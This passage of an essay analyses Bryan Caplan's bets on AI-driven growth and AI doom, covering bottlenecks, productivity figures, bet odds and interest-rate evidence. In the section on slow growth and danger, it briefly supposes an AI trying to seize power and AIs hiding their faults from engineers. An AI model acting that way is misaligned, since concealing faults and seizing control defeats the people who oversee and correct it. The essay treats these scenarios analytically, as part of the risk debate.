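Caplan answers with Kahneman's maxim again. However good a technology seems, he says, the world blocks it with hundreds of bottlenecks in resources, distribution, other technologies and politics. He considers the political ones the worst. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to assemble the right building permits. (The bet requires only 30%, so the question makes Barnett's side look harder than it is.)

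The argument is sound for bottlenecks that AI can't shorten. Suppose a power plant takes ten years to license and two years to design and build. An AI that cut the two years to nothing would shorten the whole job only from twelve years to ten. In general, if AI can't speed up a share *b* of a job's time, it can't make the job go more than 1/*b* times as fast. That limit is 1.2 for the power plant, but it would be 10 if licensing took only a tenth of the time. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also shorten the bottlenecks.

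Caplan dismisses the idea that an AI could talk regulators into approving everything, because there is an "upper bound" to how persuasive any being can be. There surely is, but ordinary lobbyists have swayed regulators, so the existence of a limit is only weak evidence against the idea.

One of his readers suggested that countries that held out against AI could be outcompeted. That could happen in time, but the holdouts would still slow world growth. Suppose a country with a fifth of the world's output let AI be used freely while the rest of the world grew by 3%. To lift world output by 30% in a year, that country would have to grow by 138%. If it already produced half of the world's output, it would have to grow by 57%. Caplan's bottlenecks therefore only have to hold in enough large economies for him to win.

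### Feast or famine

Caplan made a broader bet with Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be very good or very bad. Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. He thinks it will take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet.

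Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. Caplan decides who has won, and he promises to include output that official statistics miss, such as things AIs build in space for their own purposes. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, nobody pays, but a substitute judge will still name a winner.

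It makes sense for the bet to pay out at both extremes because the people most hopeful about AI and the people most afraid of it both expect it to be powerful. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) points out that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI risk was optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the world and see some chance that it will kill everyone, but the first belief matters more for an investor. If the bet had been on growth alone, a catastrophe would have counted as a win for Caplan's view that nothing dramatic will happen.

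The bet is still an imperfect test of that view. Neither condition requires AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved world output would count for Karnofsky. The upper threshold is also high, because quadrupling output in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2% a year. At the roughly 3% of recent decades, output would grow to only 1.8 times its starting level. Caplan would win even if AI doubled the world's growth rate. But the boom could come late. If growth stayed at 3% until 2039, five years at 21% would still reach the threshold.

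Others have since bet on a nearer date. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US output per person would rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them. The table's last column gives the probability of extreme change at which the stakes would be fair to both sides.

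| Bet | What counts as extreme | Deadline | Stakes against and for | Fair at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Barnett | World output up more than 30% in one year | January 1, 2043 | $2,000 to $500, in stocks | 20% |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output four times that of 2024, or half | End of 2044 | $5,000 to $1,000 | 17% |
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill and others | US output per person up at least 15% in one year | End of 2033 | $240,000 to $60,000 | 20% |

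The people betting on extreme change don't have to think it likely. Karnofsky could put the chance at 25% and still consider his bet a good one. If Caplan wins, that will show that the change didn't come by 2044, but not that Karnofsky was foolish to think it might.

### Slow machines and slow firms

Electricity is a good precedent for Caplan's view that AI will change the world slowly. In a conversation published as *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economists Paul Krugman and Erik Brynjolfsson discuss a classic paper by the historian Paul David on why electricity took decades to raise productivity. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Brynjolfsson says that technologies with so many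 uses rarely have a big effect by themselves, because firms have to reorganize and retrain people first.

Self-driving cars have followed a similar course. In his March 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, which Bet On It reprints, Caplan hoped to have them within ten years, a modest hope meant to show how far he was from expecting superintelligence. The ten years ran out in March 2026. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 people could hail such taxis in several American cities. The cars arrived in time, so his doubt looks too strong. But they have spread about as slowly as he would predict. Most Americans still drive themselves, almost twenty years after driverless cars completed a course of mock city streets in a 2007 contest held by the Pentagon's research agency.

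The same gap now exists on a much larger scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day after its release the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Less than four years earlier, GPT-4 couldn't work out what licensing does to mechanics' wages. People have also taken up AI very quickly, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that it alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. Yet in November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown only 2.1% in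 a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years.

Such abilities did not immediately transform the economy, which counts in Caplan's favor. But Karnofsky would also have expected fairly ordinary growth in 2026, so the productivity figure is only weak evidence for one view over the other.

Many people now share his view of the near future. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80% of each group expected little to have changed by the end of 2030. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also argue, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They expect AI's abilities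 to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and more open-ended tasks. That would help explain how AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without doing much for productivity, since a computer can check a proof line by line but nobody can check a hospital's new way of working like that.

Although these three expect slow change, they don't share Caplan's calm. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.

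### Slow growth and danger

Productivity statistics measure what businesses get out of a technology. The danger Yudkowsky describes depends on what the most capable AI can do, and that AI might still be in a laboratory with no customers. He doesn't count on an economic boom beforehand as a warning, and has said that one in which the world economy doubled within four years would fit the views of people who expect more gradual progress better than his own. The lack of a boom is therefore evidence against forecasts of explosive growth, but only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

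Caplan's favorite example of a bottleneck is nuclear power, which he says a thousand small obstacles have strangled for eight decades. Over the same period, governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Regulation kept the economic benefits of nuclear physics small but did far less to limit the danger, which Caplan himself has ranked above the danger from AI.

Some of his bottlenecks would also give more protection than others. An AI trying to seize power would ignore building permits, but it would still need electricity, materials and machines. Slow adoption would leave fewer factories, power grids and weapons that it could take over, and would give engineers more time to find faults in each generation of AI before people came to depend on it. Caplan's argument that AI will change the world slowly therefore gives some support to his optimism, provided that developers use the time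 and the AIs don't hide their faults. His growth bets can't test that optimism directly, because neither would pay out if AI killed everyone.

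## What do his bets on the end of the world show?

Caplan uses a prepaid bet on extinction, because a pessimist who won an ordinary bet would be dead and couldn't collect. The optimist pays at once, which gives the pessimist extra money to spend before the world ends. If the world doesn't end, the pessimist pays back more than he received.

### The terms

Caplan announced the first of these bets in January 2017, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100. If misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which are generous to Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would have to pay even if an AI had seized permanent control of the planet and left a few thousand people alive, which would count as AI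 doom in the usual sense. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that does exactly as it is told.

Yudkowsky explained why he made the bet in the comments on Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky proposed to exploit both streaks by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival, and the terms required Caplan to disclose this in his announcement. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". But he allowed that people might read something into the date he chose, because survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for.

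Caplan also treated doom as a secondary part of the bet, which he called "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%" (real rates are adjusted for inflation). At 5.5%, he could have doubled his money by 2030 without the bet. He thought such rates were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than the end of the world. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that its point was to put two well-known thinkers on record.

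In 2026 Caplan made the second bet, with Greg Colbourn (whose name he spells "Colburn"). Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date, now less than four years away. He argued that people who fear AI should also find the bet more attractive than in 2017, because AI has advanced so fast.

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruist movement. Grilo wanted to raise money for animal welfare and thought the risk of human extinction was about one in ten million a year. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

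### The odds

In all three bets the pessimist repays twice what he received, but this doesn't make them even-money bets on doom, because money grows in the meantime. Suppose the pessimist can earn a real interest rate *r* for *n* years, and *p* is the chance that doom arrives first. He breaks even if the money he gets now equals the expected repayment in today's terms:

1 = 2(1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)ⁿ, or *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)ⁿ / 2.

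The table uses a real rate of 2% and assumes Caplan paid Colbourn in mid-2026. The last column converts the break-even chance into a constant annual risk.

| Bet | Years to run | Real interest the pessimist pays if the world survives | Break-even chance of doom | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 16% |
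| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.5 | 22% | 46% | 16% |

The exact interest rate matters little for the short bets. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives the real yield on ten-year US government bonds in mid-November, and at that rate Colbourn's break-even chance would be 45%. The deadline matters much more. Caplan offered Colbourn the terms he had offered Yudkowsky, but they now make sense only for someone who thinks the yearly risk is about five times as high. Faster AI progress might justify such an increase, but when Caplan says pessimists should like the new bet better, he leaves out how much higher they must think the risk is.

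Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 10% should refuse both of Caplan's bets. In 2017 she would have received $100 in exchange for an expected repayment of $180, worth $139 in 2017. Yet a 10% chance of everyone dying would be an excellent reason to worry. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. That estimate had no deadline, so the chance by 2030 would be lower. Even the 33% that Scott Alexander once gave, also without a deadline, is too low to break even.

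Caplan remarks that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" and that none of them had tried to make the same bet before Colbourn. The odds are enough to explain most of that. Refusing to bet is revealing only if the person claims that doom by 2030 is more likely than not.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. Grilo expected stocks to return 5% a year after inflation, so the bet was worthwhile for him if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment. He expected about 90%. An extinction risk of one in ten million a year accounts for almost none of the missing 10%, so nearly all of it must reflect ordinary reasons for not getting paid. One of Caplan's readers had raised the same issue in 2017, suggesting that whether Yudkowsky could be relied on to repay might depend on how he came to see the risk from AI.

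### Would a sincere believer borrow?

Caplan says in a postscript to the 2026 bet that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the last years, and that anyone who took the view seriously obviously would.

Caplan is right that expecting the world to end soon is a reason to borrow. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year and can borrow at no interest. For every $10 she borrows, she expects to repay only $5, so she should borrow something. They also review evidence that people act on their life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish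 college.

But "massively" doesn't follow. Suppose the woman in the example earns $60,000 a year and each doubling of her spending gives her the same extra satisfaction. If she borrows *B* dollars this year, she has to live on 60,000 − *B* next year if the world survives. She does best by choosing the *B* that maximizes

ln(60,000 + *B*) + 0.5 ln(60,000 − *B*),

which is $20,000. That is a large loan, but it takes a one-in-two chance of extinction within a year and free credit to justify it. With a 10% chance of extinction and 10% interest, she should borrow less than $300. The extra pleasures of a final year are worth less and less as she buys more of them, while a year of poverty would be miserable if she turned out to be wrong.

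Caplan's postscript doesn't consider that people can also spend more without borrowing, by saving less for retirement. Some do borrow, according to Carl, a commenter on an essay about interest rates. He said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon, and that they were more attracted than others to cheap 30-year mortgages. He said they mostly bet on AI stocks, which pay off only if owning things still matters after transformative AI arrives.

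Lenders also limit these bets, because those who expect the world to survive want to be sure of repayment. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to stake his reputation or his house. But he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, and he had heard that a contract pledging the house probably wouldn't hold up in court. He could borrow at about 10% interest, but only by putting up cryptocurrency as collateral.

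A more awkward objection is that a pessimist who sets aside enough money to guarantee repayment seems to gain nothing. To be sure of having $500 after three and a half years at 2%, Colbourn would have to put away about $467 immediately. That would take all of Caplan's $250 and $217 of his own, leaving him less to spend before the end than if he had refused the bet. According to commenters on Grilo's post, Yudkowsky later made this objection to Colbourn's public offer of such bets, although he had taken Caplan's $100 in a bet of his own. He had never presented that bet as a good investment.

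Colbourn answered that he put the chance of surviving the next five years at about 50%, so he planned to keep about half of his wealth beyond then anyway. If doom came, that half would go unspent with or without a bet, so he would lose nothing by pledging it. The same goes for a pessimist who can repay out of future wages. The objection is strongest against someone who is certain of doom and would otherwise spend everything, but nobody should lend to such a person. Caplan's bets therefore suit pessimists who still save or work in case they are wrong.

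Colbourn bet mainly because he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and because he wanted to show that he meant what he said. One commenter told him that borrowing €10,000 and repaying around €15,000 would have been cheaper. Another thought it slightly bad to present a money-losing bet as a statement of belief when its main purpose was publicity. That complaint is partly fair, since a pessimist who values the attention may accept worse odds than his beliefs justify. An optimist may do the same because he enjoys adding to his record of wins, so we can't infer either man's probability precisely from the stakes.

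### What interest rates might say

If one believer's failure to borrow is weak evidence, perhaps the behavior of everyone together is stronger. Chow and colleagues argue that it is. Their argument starts from a standard equation in economics,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, *g* is the growth they expect, and *σ* is how much they care about spreading consumption evenly over time. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

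At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which implied about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Their model predicted a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. A 50% chance within five years would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within a decade, and that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

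In his remark about the 2017 bet, Caplan treated high interest rates and the end of the world as separate ways for the bet to turn out badly. If Chow and colleagues are right, a widespread expectation of doom would bring high rates first.

In their model, the predicted interest rate depends much more on whether powerful AI is coming than on whether it will be catastrophic. When they raised the chance that such AI would be misaligned from 0% to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates would therefore be evidence against the view that AI will transform the world soon, whether the result is expected to be terrible or wonderful.

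Critics doubt that rates reveal even this much. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply named after the efficient market hypothesis (the view that prices reflect what investors know), describes a machine that would pay out $100 the day after transformative AI arrived. The money would be worthless to the machine's last owner, because he would be dead or so rich that $100 didn't matter. He therefore shouldn't buy the machine, and since he won't, nobody should buy it earlier to resell. An investor who foresees doom can spend more on himself, but he can't profit by correcting the market. On this account, rates would move only if tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their habits, so they reflect the views of the upper middle class more than those of experts.

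Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They granted that the market might never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight, but pointed out that borrowing would still be worthwhile. That is true for an individual who can find a lender. But low interest rates still don't show that the future is safe, because the few people who foresaw the danger couldn't borrow enough to raise rates worldwide.

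Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI might greatly improve what a dollar can buy, as happened with televisions. People would then have a reason to save more, and rates would fall. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple theory predicts that long-term yields should have risen, but they fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, caution that the fall needn't mean that investors expect less growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can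 download, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed ones.

Real rates have since risen. The ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and EconoTimes put it at 2.92% in November 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September came from real rates, not expected inflation. A believer in doom could cite this as a sign that investors are starting to take doom seriously, but heavy borrowing to build data centers would also push rates up. Caplan can take some comfort that rates remain far below 5.5%.

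### If the world is still here in 2030

Caplan will very probably win both bets, if only because no one would be left to record a loss. The more likely the pessimists thought doom was by each bet's deadline, the more a win should count against them.

In the comments on Caplan's 2016 reply, Yudkowsky gave a horizon of 8 to 40 years, which runs from 2024 to 2056. He said the lower limit partly reflected how little he could do in less than eight years. To show how badly people judge such dates, he cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who thought useful nuclear energy was fifty years away just two years before he oversaw the first reactor. On a crude estimate, someone who was sure AI would kill everyone within Yudkowsky's range, and considered every date in it equally likely, would put the chance of doom before 2030 at 18%. That is about half the chance the 2017 bet required, so on these numbers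 Yudkowsky had no financial reason to accept it.

Survival wouldn't be much evidence against her view either. Someone who began by giving her view and Caplan's equal weight would lower the probability of hers only to 45% if people survived to 2030. Survival would be stronger evidence against Colbourn's view. Grilo reports that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, which means nearly a 50% chance of doom before their bet falls due. If people are still alive then, someone who began by giving Colbourn's view and Caplan's equal weight should lower the probability of Colbourn's from 50% to about 33%.

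Yudkowsky's other remark from 2016, about life going on as usual two years after an AI passed for human, would make a better test because it depends on what AI can do rather than on a fixed date. He added that he would be shocked if the world even got as far as such an AI, since he thought it would have to be strictly superhuman to pass. If everyone agreed that an AI had passed in 2027, an ordinary New Year's Day in 2030 would be strong evidence against his model. But people may not agree on whether an AI has passed, because even one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could fail if the questioner found one thing that people do easily and it does badly.

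Caplan can win his bets without being right that advanced AI will obey its owners, because he also wins if governments halt its development or if superintelligence takes until 2035 or later. A reader of the 2017 announcement described a bet that comes closer to the disagreement. The reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a misaligned superintelligence and the world survived it.
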